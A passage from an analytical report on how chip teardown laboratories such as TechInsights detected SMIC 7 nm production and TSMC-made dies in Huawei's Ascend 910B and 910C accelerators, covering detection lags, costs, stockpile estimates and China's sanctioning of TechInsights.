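TechInsights had already examined SMIC's earlier 7 nm process, N+1, in the MinerVA chip. Hutcheson explains that TechInsights called the Kirin's process N+2 because its cells were shorter and smaller than those on N+1. Without the miner, the laboratory would have had only SMIC's 14 nm chips to compare with the Kirin.

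It also helped that analysts were already watching for a 5G phone from Huawei, since research firms had told Reuters in July that they expected one. TechInsights had a strong commercial reason to put other work aside, because a quick answer would make headlines around the world. A routine sample in an inspection programme is unlikely to get the same priority, so 24 hours is better read as the speed of an emergency job than as a normal turnaround.

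Hutcheson had already called the phone "likely a major technological milestone" in his first article, so the laboratory started with expectations. The later measurements of the die make it unlikely that those expectations affected the result.

### A miner that nobody opened for a year

The MinerVA case depends on two dates, and the evidence for one of them, July 2021, is weaker than most reports suggest. Tom's Hardware, in *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*, reported that the chips had been shipping since then. The date probably comes from MinerVA itself. According to Finbold's *Chinese firm advances Bitcoin mining chip technology defying U.S. sanctions*, the company claimed on its website that mass production of a 7 nm chip had started in July 2021, but did not name the manufacturer. A company selling mining machines might well exaggerate how early it had a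 working chip, and starting mass production is not the same as shipping.

The other date is firmer. TechPowerUp's *Chinese SMIC Ships 7 nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Design* (2022) appeared on 21 July 2022 and cited TechInsights' analysis. TechInsights must have reached its finding earlier, but how much earlier is unclear. Tom's Hardware credited SemiAnalysis with drawing attention to the finding, which suggests that some of TechInsights' readers could see it before the wider press noticed.

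How long SMIC's production went undetected depends on what MinerVA meant by mass production. CSIS estimates that making and packaging an advanced chip takes four to six months. If SMIC started the first wafers in July 2021, public discovery came 12 months after production began, and perhaps six to eight months after anyone could have bought a miner. If finished chips were already shipping in July 2021, SMIC must have started the wafers in early 2021, and discovery came about 16 to 18 months later.

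There were public hints during this time. *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* reports that SMIC had announced a 7 nm tape-out (the handover of a finished design to the foundry) for the Chinese designer Innosilicon in 2020. MinerVA then advertised a 7 nm chip without saying who had made it. An inspector who followed Chinese chip designers' websites could have ordered a miner because of that omission alone. The chip was hard to find mainly because few people buy mining machines, and fewer still would expect a foundry's newest process in one.

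In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, TechInsights' answers to questions about the discovery, Abt expected SMIC's 7 nm production capability to be very limited. TechInsights also described the miner chip as a low-volume product. A foundry's first chips on a new node may therefore be the hardest for a buyer to obtain, although an inspector most needs them to discover the node early.

The miner was also a poor specimen for judging the whole process, because a laboratory can measure only the structures a chip contains, however long it spends on the die. Mining chips use little memory, so this one probably lacked the standard memory cells that TechInsights required for what it called a true 7 nm process. A teardown could show that SMIC could make small logic transistors, but not that it could make the dense memory a phone or AI processor needs. TechInsights found that memory more than a year later,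 in the Kirin 9000s.

### Where the time goes

The interval between production and public knowledge has several stages, and the two chips spent very different amounts of time in them.

| Stage | MinerVA miner | Mate 60 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Production to sale | Mass production from July 2021, by MinerVA's account; first sale undated | Probably four to six months |
| Sale to purchase | Unknown, possibly many months | Less than a week, including delivery to Ottawa |
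| Purchase to first finding | Unpublished | About a day in the laboratory |
| First finding to full report | Comparison with TSMC's 7 nm process, undated | Floorplan report probably in September 2023; process-flow report undated |
| Private report to public knowledge | Public by 21 July 2022; date of private report unknown | A few days at most; public by 4 September 2023 |

If CSIS's estimate holds, the Mate 60 Pro's day in the laboratory was less than 1% of the time from the first wafers to the newspaper reports. A month in the laboratory would have added less than a quarter to the total. Most of the lag was manufacturing time, which an inspector who has to buy finished products cannot shorten. A foundry that started misdeclaring its output would normally have several months before the first chip left the supply chain, and longer if the customer built up stock before launch.

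It is harder to tell how much of the year in the MinerVA case went to laboratory work, because TechInsights has not published when it bought the miner or how long it worked on it. The Mate 60 Pro case shows that a first identification need not take months, although in 2022 TechInsights had no earlier SMIC 7 nm die to compare with the miner's chip. Much of the year probably passed before anyone thought of buying the miner.

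Full reports take longer, but detection seldom has to wait for them. The public learned about the Kirin 9000s before TechInsights had finished its detailed studies. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro ALN-AL00 Smartphone* refers to a floorplan report whose number, DFR-2309-801, suggests it dates from September 2023. The more detailed *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the hundreds of manufacturing steps. Reports on the Kirin 9030 came in the same order, with a first finding on 11 December 2025, a floorplan analysis in January 2026 and a process-flow analysis after the initial teardown.

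The additional work matters if someone disputes the first finding. TechInsights first wrote, in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, that SMIC "appears to have used" 7 nm technology, and Tom's Hardware quoted TechInsights as saying that initial images suggested a close copy of TSMC's process. TechInsights then compared the chip with one from TSMC's 7 nm process. In *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, it confirmed the node and reported similarities between the two processes. An inspector could use a first finding to decide where to look next, but would want the comparison before accusing a foundry of a false declaration.

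How long a private finding takes to become public depends on who paid for the work and what the laboratory wants to sell. TechInsights offered a short brief on the Mate 60 Pro free to anyone who registered, and kept the full reports for subscribers. Publicity about such a phone is good advertising for the laboratory. A client who commissions a teardown for its own use may prefer to keep the result secret, so the public might never learn that a laboratory had detected anything. Under a production limit, the inspector's contract would have to specify who receives the finding and when.

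### Costs at each depth of analysis

The device being dissected is the only part of a teardown's cost with a clear public price. Electronics360, in its account of a TechInsights teardown, gives $1,235.36 for the Mate 60 Pro+, which is more expensive than the Mate 60 Pro but has the same processor. Destroying five of these phones would cost a laboratory about $6,200. A reference die can be much cheaper. The Helio G99 comes in phones costing around $100, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Neither price indicates what a mining machine or a server card would cost.

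An inspector can get a photograph of the die for free if someone has already published one, as SemiAnalysis did for the Kirin 9030 outside its paywall. TechInsights sells annotated floorplans through its subscription platform and asks interested readers to contact it. Making these images takes little work compared with process analysis, since the laboratory mainly has to expose the die and image it from above.

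Process reports are sold commercially, but their prices are not publicly listed. The French research company Yole Group, for example, offers its own study of the Kirin 9000s, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*, with measurements of the package and die, electron microscopy, a reconstructed process flow and an estimate of manufacturing cost. Its product page gives no price. TechInsights' subscriptions spread the cost of one teardown over many customers, so even a known fee would be a poor estimate of what it costs to analyse a chip that only one government wants examined.

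Laboratories do that kind of job to order. SemiAnalysis takes orders for custom teardowns through its sales staff but doesn't list a rate. None of the three companies posts a price for full circuit extraction, which would probably be the most expensive option by far.

Imaging a chip's full circuitry takes much longer than imaging the cross-sections used to identify its process. Suppose a laboratory images the 107 mm² Kirin 9000s with pixels 10 nm across. Each layer has about 1.07 trillion pixels, so a microscope recording a million pixels per second would need about 12 days for one layer and two months for the five finest, not counting repeated images or damaged specimens. Faster microscopes, or several working at once, would shorten this, but engineers would still have to turn the images into a circuit diagram. The cross-sections are at most a few micrometres wide, so the microscope covers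 only a tiny fraction of that area.

### Building a laboratory

An inspectorate that did not want to depend on commercial firms would have to build its own laboratory. The most recent example is SemiAnalysis, which spent about a year and a half building a facility in Oregon before announcing it in June 2026. Its founder has put the cost at tens of millions of dollars. Ahmad and Wagner report that the laboratory had already earned money from teardowns of data-centre chips, including an optical component made for a major TSMC customer, so some capacity was available in less than 18 months.

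Equipment on this scale need not make each analysis expensive if the laboratory analyses enough chips. Suppose a laboratory costs $30 million and lasts ten years. Its capital cost is $3 million a year, or $30,000 per die at 100 dies a year and $3,000 at 1,000. Staff, maintenance, specimens and interest would add to both figures, perhaps substantially. A laboratory kept for rare emergencies would therefore cost far more per chip than one with steady work, so there is an advantage in hiring a company that already has other customers.

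Besides equipment, a new laboratory would also need a collection of known dies like the one that made the Mate 60 Pro analysis so quick. It could buy references for current processes, but older or obscure products might no longer be available, so it would need to start collecting well before its first difficult case.

### A concentrated industry

Few companies can do this work commercially on chips from the newest nodes, and mergers have reduced the choice. TechInsights absorbed its Canadian competitor Chipworks in June 2016, according to Unquote's *Epiris sells TechInsights to Oakley in final exit from Axio*. The private equity firm Oakley Capital bought a majority stake the following year and said it would look to invest up to $49.9 million in TechInsights' expansion. In 2021 one Oakley fund agreed to sell its stake, and a second agreed to take a majority alongside funds from the private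 equity firm CVC. CVC's *Oakley agrees sale of TechInsights and follow on investment* (2021) puts the selling fund's gross return at about 18.8 times its investment.

SemiAnalysis presented its laboratory as an answer to this concentration. It accused TechInsights of underinvestment and claimed that the company had faced "virtually no credible competition for decades" and was up for sale. All of this comes from a competitor's advertisement. The remark about competition is hard to reconcile with Chipworks, which existed until 2016. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, noted that nobody had officially confirmed the sale. Underinvestment could explain the investors' high return, but so could rapid growth or a low purchase price. SemiAnalysis also claims higher revenue than TechInsights. Even if true, this would be weak evidence about their laboratories, because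 SemiAnalysis also sells research and newsletters.

Laboratory capacity is a more practical concern for an inspector than either company's ownership. In its March 2026 results, Oakley Capital Investments, a listed company that invests in Oakley's funds, credited the AI boom with raising demand for TechInsights' services. The extra revenue may pay for more microscopes, but until then an inspector's samples would compete with urgent work for chip makers and investors, and the laboratory could reasonably put higher-paying customers first. An inspector could avoid this by reserving laboratory time in advance, but would have to pay for it even when there was nothing suspicious to open.

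Depending on one supplier also leaves the inspector vulnerable to anything that disrupts it. China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, and a new owner could decide that government inspection work was not worth such trouble. A second laboratory reduces this risk if it can obtain its own specimens and does not rely on the first laboratory's reference dies.

The laboratories' customers create a possible conflict of interest. TechInsights' *Featured Reports* markets analysis to foundries as well as to chip designers and equipment companies, so if TechInsights checked a foundry's declarations for a government, it might be judging one of its own subscribers. There is no sign that this affected its findings on SMIC, which it announced prominently. But a conflict would more likely lead a laboratory not to open a particular chip, or not to publish, and outsiders would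 struggle to notice either. An inspector could guard against this by choosing the chips itself and keeping the right to publish the results.

A second laboratory may not identify a chip's process independently. Yole's study of the Kirin 9000s confirmed that the chip was made differently from the Kirin 9000, but Yole writes that it "assumed" the new chip used SMIC's N+2 process. To get an independent identification, the inspector would have to send the second laboratory a bare die with the markings removed.

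## The Ascend 910B: a TSMC-made die found in a Huawei processor

In 2024 TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B card, Huawei's AI accelerator for data centres, and found that TSMC had made the main die, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Much of the industry had assumed that SMIC made the 910B, as Yole had correctly assumed of the Kirin 9000s. The die reportedly matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denies any connection with Huawei. This is close to what market sampling is meant to catch, since the chips went to a company other than the customer in the foundry's records.

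### An accelerator credited to SMIC

The US government tightened its restrictions on Huawei in May 2020 but let shipments continue for 120 days, until mid-September, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Breaks Silence On Reports It Shipped Advanced AI Chips*. Until then, TSMC made the original Ascend 910, which Huawei had launched in 2019. The 910's package held a large compute die with the AI cores, a smaller die for input and output, and four stacks of HBM.

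CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the successor, the 910B, to 2022. With TSMC excluded, SMIC was the obvious manufacturer, and heise online's *Chinese chips* reported that SMIC was apparently making the chip on its 7 nm process. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* cites earlier reports that TSMC had uncovered a plan to have the 910B made in its factories and refused the work.

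CSET noticed that the 910B had fewer active AI cores than the 910 and, on the assumption that SMIC made the dies, thought the likely reason was poor yields or limited capacity there. If TSMC made the dies, SMIC's yields cannot explain the lower count. Bloomberg's first report on the teardown concluded instead that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips of its own. Misidentifying a die's manufacturer can therefore distort estimates of a country's chipmaking ability.

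### What the card contained

TechInsights ground down the processor from its Atlas 300T A2 card and attributed the main die to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7 nm process designed for high clock speeds, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. The package resembled CoWoS-S, TSMC's method of mounting a processor and its HBM side by side on a sheet of silicon wiring, but the analysts suspected it was a Chinese copy. If they were right, TSMC supplied only the die and another company combined it with the memory. TSMC may therefore never have seen the finished accelerator, although the layout it manufactured presumably included the memory connections.

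Outsiders cannot follow TechInsights' reasoning as they can for the Kirin 9030. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) explains that the finding became public on 22 October 2024 through people who spoke anonymously because the report was not public. They said that TechInsights had taken apart "at least one" accelerator. TechInsights (2025) later confirmed that it had completed package and die analyses of the 910B in 2024, but did not repeat the result. The best public evidence that TSMC made the die is that TSMC reacted by stopping supplies to a customer, which it is unlikely to have done if SMIC had made the die.

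That reaction makes it very unlikely that the die was an SMIC copy, as heise online had suggested it might be. Old stock was harder to rule out. heise online notes that Huawei had reportedly stockpiled chips worth billions of euros in 2020, and that its Qingyun L540 laptop, unveiled in late 2023, used a TSMC-made processor from that year. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that the processor was packaged in week 35 of 2020, shortly before the cut-off. A die is made before it is packaged, so the laptop's die was old stock.

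A later packaging date would have been much less useful for the 910B. If a Chinese company packaged the die in 2023, TSMC might have made it a few months or three years earlier. The die could not have been left over from the original 910, because that chip was much smaller and TSMC made it on a different process, N7+. But TSMC could have made a first batch of the new design just before the deadline. To exclude that, investigators needed to know when TSMC had taken the order and shipped the dies.

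### From the die to Sophgo

TechInsights told TSMC about its finding, and TSMC informed the US government, according to Quartz, which cites Reuters. A Taiwanese official told the news agency AFP that TSMC discovered on 11 October 2024 that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had reached Huawei. AFP's report appears in Fortune as *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). TSMC halted shipments to that customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities. The public learned of the teardown eleven days after TSMC's discovery.

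TSMC did not identify the customer to Taiwan's economic ministry, which could tell AFP only that it was an old client from before the September 2020 deadline. By 29 October, TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) was citing a Reuters report that Huawei had ordered the chips through Sophgo. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* describes Sophgo as a 2020 spin-off from Bitmain, a Chinese company best known for bitcoin-mining chips. If the ministry was right, Sophgo must have become a TSMC customer within months of its founding, unless the ministry was counting TSMC's earlier dealings with Bitmain.

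TechInsights identified the process by measuring the die, but further examination could not have identified Sophgo as the customer, because everyone who buys TSMC's 7 nm service gets the same process. TSMC could compare the pattern on the suspect die with the layouts it had on file and see which customer had ordered it. A die this large contains billions of transistors, so two designers would not arrive at the same pattern by chance. A match would show almost conclusively which order the die came from, but not what happened to it after delivery.

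Sophgo publicly denied ever having had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. It said that it complied with US export controls and had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it was not involved. heise online gives another reason to doubt the accusation, which is that helping Huawei would be a great risk for Bitmain, which shares a co-founder with Sophgo and depends on TSMC's advanced processes. A large enough payment could have outweighed that risk, and the denial doesn't explain how a die that Sophgo had ordered ended up in a Huawei card. Someone might have misused Sophgo's name, or a buyer might have resold its chips. Resale is the less convincing explanation because the die appears to be Huawei's own design.

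Huawei said that it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the 2020 rules took effect, and denied ever having launched the 910B. The second denial may be true in the narrow sense that Huawei held no launch, but the product existed, since TechInsights had bought one. The first is harder to assess, because Huawei might not regard an order in another company's name as its own production. Similarly, TSMC's statement that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 could be accurate about the customers in TSMC's books but wrong about who received the chips.

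The US government evidently did not accept Sophgo's account. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). It also issued its rule on foundry declarations that month. But the published case against Sophgo still depends on unnamed people who described the match to reporters. Nobody has published the order, the layout or the delivery records, so outsiders have to rely on TSMC and the US authorities far more to identify the customer than to identify the foundry.

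TSMC had good reasons to search its files. Its Taiwanese factories are subject to US export controls because their equipment contains US technology, and it could say that a customer had deceived it. A foundry that had knowingly misdeclared its output would want to hide a match. It could deny finding one, or show an order from a customer that no longer existed. Under a production limit, an inspector would therefore need copies of the foundry's layouts and order records made before the suspicious chip turned up.

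### Why a photograph of the die did not reveal the foundry

A die photographer known as Kurnalsalts published images of the compute dies from the Ascend 910 and 910B. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* described the 910B die as made by SMIC, probably on the N+1 process. That attribution conflicts with TechInsights' finding, but the article's measurements are still useful.

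| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 14.6 × 31.25 mm | 21.32 × 31.22 mm |
| Area | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |
| AI cores visible | 32 | 25 |
| Die area per AI core | 14.3 mm² | 26.6 mm² |
| Process reported by TechInsights | TSMC N7+ | TSMC N7HPC |

The newer die is 46% larger and has 22% fewer AI cores, so it uses 87% more area per core. Tom's Hardware suggested that either SMIC's process was much less dense than TSMC's, or Huawei had enlarged the cores so much that it included fewer of them. It called the second explanation unlikely, but TechInsights later attributed the die to TSMC, which ruled out the first. N7HPC may be somewhat less dense than N7+, because foundries often use larger cells to gain speed, but that alone is unlikely to explain an 87% increase. Huawei probably redesigned the cores, as Kurnalsalts believed when he labelled them "New DaVinci", after the original's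 DaVinci cores.

The floorplan was ambiguous because area depends on both the design and the process. The AI cores in the 910B had changed too much to be compared the way Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with its predecessor. An analyst might have tried the same comparison on a small block of memory, if the image was sharp enough and both chips contained the same kind. Even then, a similar density would not have distinguished TSMC's 7 nm process from SMIC's, because the two differ in features far too small to see in an ordinary optical photograph. Visible light can resolve details down to about 200 nm, while the gates on such dies are less than 70 nm apart.

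The original Ascend 910 was a good reference for the 910B's design but a less suitable one for its process. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers a specimen from the earlier Atlas 300T card, including its HBM interfaces and matrix-multiplication blocks. If similar blocks appear in Huawei's next accelerator, an analyst can be fairly confident that the two designs are related. But the original was made on TSMC's N7+, which used EUV for some layers, while the 910B die was made on N7HPC, which belongs to the older N7 family. A laboratory that compared only these two dies would have found differences and might have taken them as evidence that SMIC made the 910B. It would also need a die from N7 itself, which should be easy to find because TSMC sold that process to many customers.

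The photographs also bear on whether TSMC should have recognised the order as Huawei's. The differences in size, core count and process suggest the extensive redesign that heise online thought Huawei would have needed to get the order past TSMC. But Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* describes the chip Sophgo ordered as closely resembling the original. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the US think tank RAND, made an argument that does not depend on the resemblance. He told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this chip for any company headquartered in China, because it was designed for AI and could be diverted to a restricted buyer such as Huawei.

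After the teardown, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* still mistakenly stated that SMIC made the 910B and that TSMC had nothing to do with it. SMIC may well have made some 910Bs, but the card TechInsights examined had a die made by TSMC. One card is not enough to estimate how many each company made.

### How many dies TSMC made

Three estimates of the quantity appeared in 2025, and none of them came from dissecting chips.

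CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that government officials told CSIS researchers that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. CSIS qualifies the claim with "if true". The officials may have seen TSMC's records, which would make theirs the best number available, but CSIS does not identify them or explain how they knew.

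In April 2025, Reuters reported that, according to Heim, nearly three million chips matched the design Sophgo had ordered and had likely ended up with Huawei. Reuters did not explain how he arrived at the total.

About a week later *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), put the number of dies at 2.9 million and the value of the wafers at about $500 million. They credit their own model of the data-centre industry but don't show the calculation. They say the dies could make 800,000 units of the 910B, with one die each, and 1.05 million of its successor, with two. That adds up to exactly 2.9 million, so one of the figures was probably calculated from the others. The $500 million is half of the $1 billion penalty that Reuters had just reported as possible, under rules that allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. SemiAnalysis may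 have worked backwards from the penalty, in which case its estimate would add little to what Reuters' sources had already disclosed.

The die's size allows a rough check of whether 2.9 million dies could have cost $500 million. About 80 whole dies of 666 mm² fit on a 300 mm wafer, so TSMC would have needed at least 36,000 wafers, at an average price of at most about $13,800 each. If only 70% of the dies worked, it would have needed about 52,000 wafers, at roughly $9,700 each. These prices are believable, so the two figures are consistent, but confirming either would take records such as TSMC's invoices.

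Six months earlier, a few days after the teardown became public, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) of SemiAnalysis wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers through Sophgo and other Chinese design firms. They considered this a low volume compared with the tens of thousands they believed SMIC had run for the 910B. Even 9,000 wafers would yield no more than 720,000 of these dies, about a quarter of the later estimate of 2.9 million. By April 2025, SemiAnalysis believed that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies. Estimates normally change with new information, but a change this large is a reason to treat the 2.9 million figure as approximate.

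One reason SemiAnalysis gave for its new view was that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others had contained TSMC dies. This is much better evidence about TSMC's share than a single card, although SemiAnalysis does not report how many specimens there were. If SMIC had made a quarter of the accelerators, ten cards chosen at random would still all contain TSMC dies about 6% of the time. The buyers also took whatever they could get, and they might never have encountered an SMIC die if Huawei sent those to different customers.

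CSIS's "more than two million" is consistent with the two higher figures, so two to three million is a reasonable range. The agreement between Heim and SemiAnalysis does little to narrow that range, because they published within days of each other and may have relied on the same information.

### How long detection took

The detection lag ended with TSMC's discovery on 11 October 2024. Its start is much less certain because the public accounts do not say when TSMC began the first wafers for Sophgo. Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's production in 2023 and 2024. If production began in 2023, the lag was between 9 and 21 months.

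TSMC may also have started the wafers earlier. If the first cards Huawei reportedly sold to cloud companies in 2022 already contained TSMC dies, and production took the four to six months that CSIS describes as usual, TSMC would have started them between July 2021 and August 2022. The lag would be 25 to 39 months.

If the 2022 deliveries took place, TSMC is a more likely source for the first cards than SMIC, which makes the longer lag more plausible. SMIC's only publicly known 7 nm product that year was the small mining chip, in which TechInsights had not found the dense memory that an AI processor needs. A 666 mm² accelerator would have been a big step from there. But SMIC could still have supplied the first cards, and TSMC could have started later. The evidence for the deliveries is also second-hand, so the defensible range for the lag is 9 to 39 months.

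TechInsights has not published when it bought the card, so the time spent finding one cannot be separated from the time in the laboratory. The delay may have been longer because the 910B, unlike the Mate 60 Pro's processor, was already believed to be made by SMIC, which gave laboratories less reason to look for a card.

TSMC had already made all of the two to three million dies by the time of its halt. If it had produced 2.9 million at a steady rate, each month of earlier detection would have kept about 74,000 dies from Huawei on the longest lag and about 310,000 on the shortest. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei's stock was large enough to supply much of its accelerator production through 2024 and 2025. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in the 910C as well.

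## The Ascend 910C: dating old stock, and China's ban on TechInsights

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's successor to the 910B, combines two 910B dies in one package. On 25 August 2025 TechInsights announced that it had received a 910C and completed its first analyses, which it released to subscribers. It did not say when the chip had arrived. Huawei began mass shipments in 2025, so TechInsights completed these analyses at most eight months after those shipments began.

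The public learned the result on 3 October, from Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the dies. If it had already identified the foundry in August, its subscribers found out over five weeks before the public did.

The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. One sample contained memory from Samsung and another from its South Korean rival SK Hynix, according to the full Bloomberg story, which a forum user reposted as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*. As with the Mate 80 phones, a laboratory that opened only one sample would have missed a memory supplier.

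TSMC replied that the 910C appeared to contain the dies TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not newer ones. It said it had made and shipped none of those dies since then. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the US restrictions of 2020. Samsung said it complied with US export rules and had no business relationships with the entities those rules cover. Huawei was closed for a week-long holiday and did not comment. Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei had obtained the memory.

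### Old stock or a new breach

TSMC may have made a die found in an accelerator from 2025 before October 2024, when it stopped supplying the customer linked to Sophgo, or someone may have got another order past TSMC afterwards. The first case would reveal no breach beyond the one already known, but the second would mean that TSMC's new precautions had failed.

A laboratory can check only one of the two claims in TSMC's reply. By comparing dies, it can confirm that the 910C uses the same design and process as the 910B, but the match doesn't show when TSMC made them. A foundry prints each layer through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and the same masks would produce the same die in 2023 and in 2025.

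The match makes a new breach less likely. By the end of 2024 TSMC knew that this layout had reached Huawei, so a front company that ordered it again would have submitted a design TSMC was sure to look for. A new attempt would more probably have used a changed layout or a newer process. This reasoning holds only if the foundry wants to catch such an order. If a foundry secretly restarted production itself, a matching die would not be evidence of its innocence.

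In an intermediate case, TSMC made the dies before the halt but a middleman passed them to Huawei later. No examination of the silicon could reveal that, because moving a die between warehouses does not change it.

### Which marks can date a chip

The most familiar mark is the date code on a package, which normally gives the week of assembly. The die inside must have been made by then. That was enough for the Qingyun laptop, but it helps little with the 910C, because Huawei's partners were still assembling these chips in 2025.

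Designers often put tiny labels in a die's metal layers, such as a year or a revision letter that changes when they replace a mask. These labels can show the earliest date a foundry could have made the die. If a die carries a revision from 2025, TSMC cannot have made it in 2023. An older revision doesn't prove that the die is old, because a foundry can keep using the same masks for years.

The memory generation sets an earliest date only for the finished package, which can't have been assembled before that memory existed. For the 910C this is a very weak limit, because Samsung and SK Hynix introduced HBM2E years ago. One would expect old memory in a stockpile, but a company under sanctions might also buy it today because it can't get anything better. The supplier's identity doesn't show when the memory was bought either. The US restricted sales of HBM2 and later generations to China as a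 whole only in late 2024, so until then another Chinese company could have bought the stacks and passed them on.

Some chips also store a production lot number in one-time fuses, which would be much better evidence. To read it, an outside laboratory would need a working chip and would have to know how the designer encoded the number. The inspector would then depend on the foundry again to look up the lot in its records.

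### Counting the stockpile

Estimating how long the stock could last is another way to judge whether the dies are old. Estimates of how many 910B dies TSMC made range from two million to 2.9 million. In its breakdown of the higher figure, SemiAnalysis set aside 800,000 dies for the 910B. Each 910C needs two dies. TrendForce, summarising the CSIS study, reports that about 75% of the 910Cs had "completed the advanced packaging process". If that means the other quarter were lost, the stock would have allowed the following output.

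| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Left after 800,000 single-die 910Bs | 1.2 million | 2.1 million |
| 910Cs if every package works | 600,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 910Cs if a quarter of packages fail | 450,000 | about 790,000 |

Notebookcheck gives an expected output of 653,000 910Cs, apparently for 2025. The high estimate covers that with some dies left over, even after the packaging losses. SemiAnalysis similarly told Bloomberg that Huawei had enough dies for the 910C through 2025. On the low estimate, the stock would have fallen short, and Huawei would have needed either SMIC's dies or a new source.

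TSMC dies are therefore expected in the 2025 samples, given the known stockpile, and are poor evidence of a new breach. The same dies in a card assembled late in 2026 would be more suspicious but not conclusive, because estimates of the stockpile differ by almost a million dies and Huawei could make it last longer by using more dies from SMIC. To use this test, an inspector would need a reliable count of the stockpile on the day a production limit began.

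### What a few cards reveal about total output

TechInsights has not published how many 910Cs it opened, but finding memory from two suppliers implies at least two. Bloomberg wrote only that "at least some" of the processors contained the foreign parts. TechPowerUp (2025) put Huawei's capacity at 805,000 910Cs a year, using both the TSMC stockpile and new dies from SMIC. If that is right, some 910Cs have TSMC dies and others have SMIC dies, and TechInsights happened to find only those with TSMC dies.

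A handful of specimens can easily miss a supplier with a small share, and a later section gives the probabilities. Those probabilities assume random samples, but these samples were not random. Huawei may have used the TSMC dies first and turned to SMIC's as the stock ran down, in which case cards from early 2025 would overstate TSMC's share of the year's production. If several cards came from one reseller, they may also have come from one production batch, and opening five would then reveal little more than opening one.

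Buying one card with TSMC dies and one with SMIC dies would show that Huawei uses both foundries, but not how much each supplies. A buyer could easily get such a pair whether SMIC supplied 20% of the dies or 80%.

### The Ascend 950

Little public evidence from 2026 shows who makes Huawei's accelerator dies. The Russian technology site CNews reported in *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип* (2026) that Huawei would start shipping the Ascend 950PR by the end of March, on a card called the Atlas 350. The specifications are Huawei's own claims, and no laboratory appears to have published a teardown of a 950-series chip.

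Such a teardown would probably be more informative than another one of the 910C. The 950PR is a new product. If its die has a new layout, it cannot be left over from the 910B stockpile, and TSMC would have needed new masks to make it. A TSMC die in an Atlas 350 would therefore be strong evidence of a second diversion, whereas an SMIC die would show that SMIC can now make Huawei's current accelerator, at least in some quantity.

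CNews reports up to 112 GB of HBM that Huawei developed itself, which could relieve the memory shortage that SemiAnalysis expected to limit Chinese production by the end of 2025. But Huawei could have developed the memory and had another company make it, or assembled its own stacks from another company's dies. Cross-sections and die markings could also show whether the memory came from a Chinese manufacturer such as CXMT or from old Korean stock.

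### China lists TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, six days after the Bloomberg story, China's commerce ministry put TechInsights and 13 other foreign organisations on its unreliable entity list. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that the listed entities may not take part in imports or exports related to China or make new investments there. People and organisations in China may not do business or cooperate with them, and in particular may not send them data or sensitive information.

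The ban names TechInsights Inc. and nine subsidiaries, including the market-research firm Strategy Analytics and TechInsights' companies in Europe, Japan, South Korea and the US. The Japanese trade-control organisation CISTEC translated the announcement in *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025). CISTEC notes that earlier listings had mainly used the first two prohibitions, and infers that the ministry added the prohibition on data with TechInsights in mind. That is plausible, since most of the other listed companies were defence firms, but the list also included Recorded Future, an American intelligence firm that would also have uses for Chinese data.

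MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, accused the group of cooperating militarily and technically with Taiwan, making "egregious statements" about China, and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which accusation applied to whom. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* gives the Huawei teardowns as the most likely reason for TechInsights' inclusion.

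Trade talks may also explain the timing. Ji and Ma report in *China sanctions US defence firms, chip data provider in latest curbs* that China announced new controls on rare earths the same day, shortly before an expected meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. An economist told them that Beijing could be seeking leverage for the meeting. The teardowns may have made TechInsights a target, while the talks determined the date.

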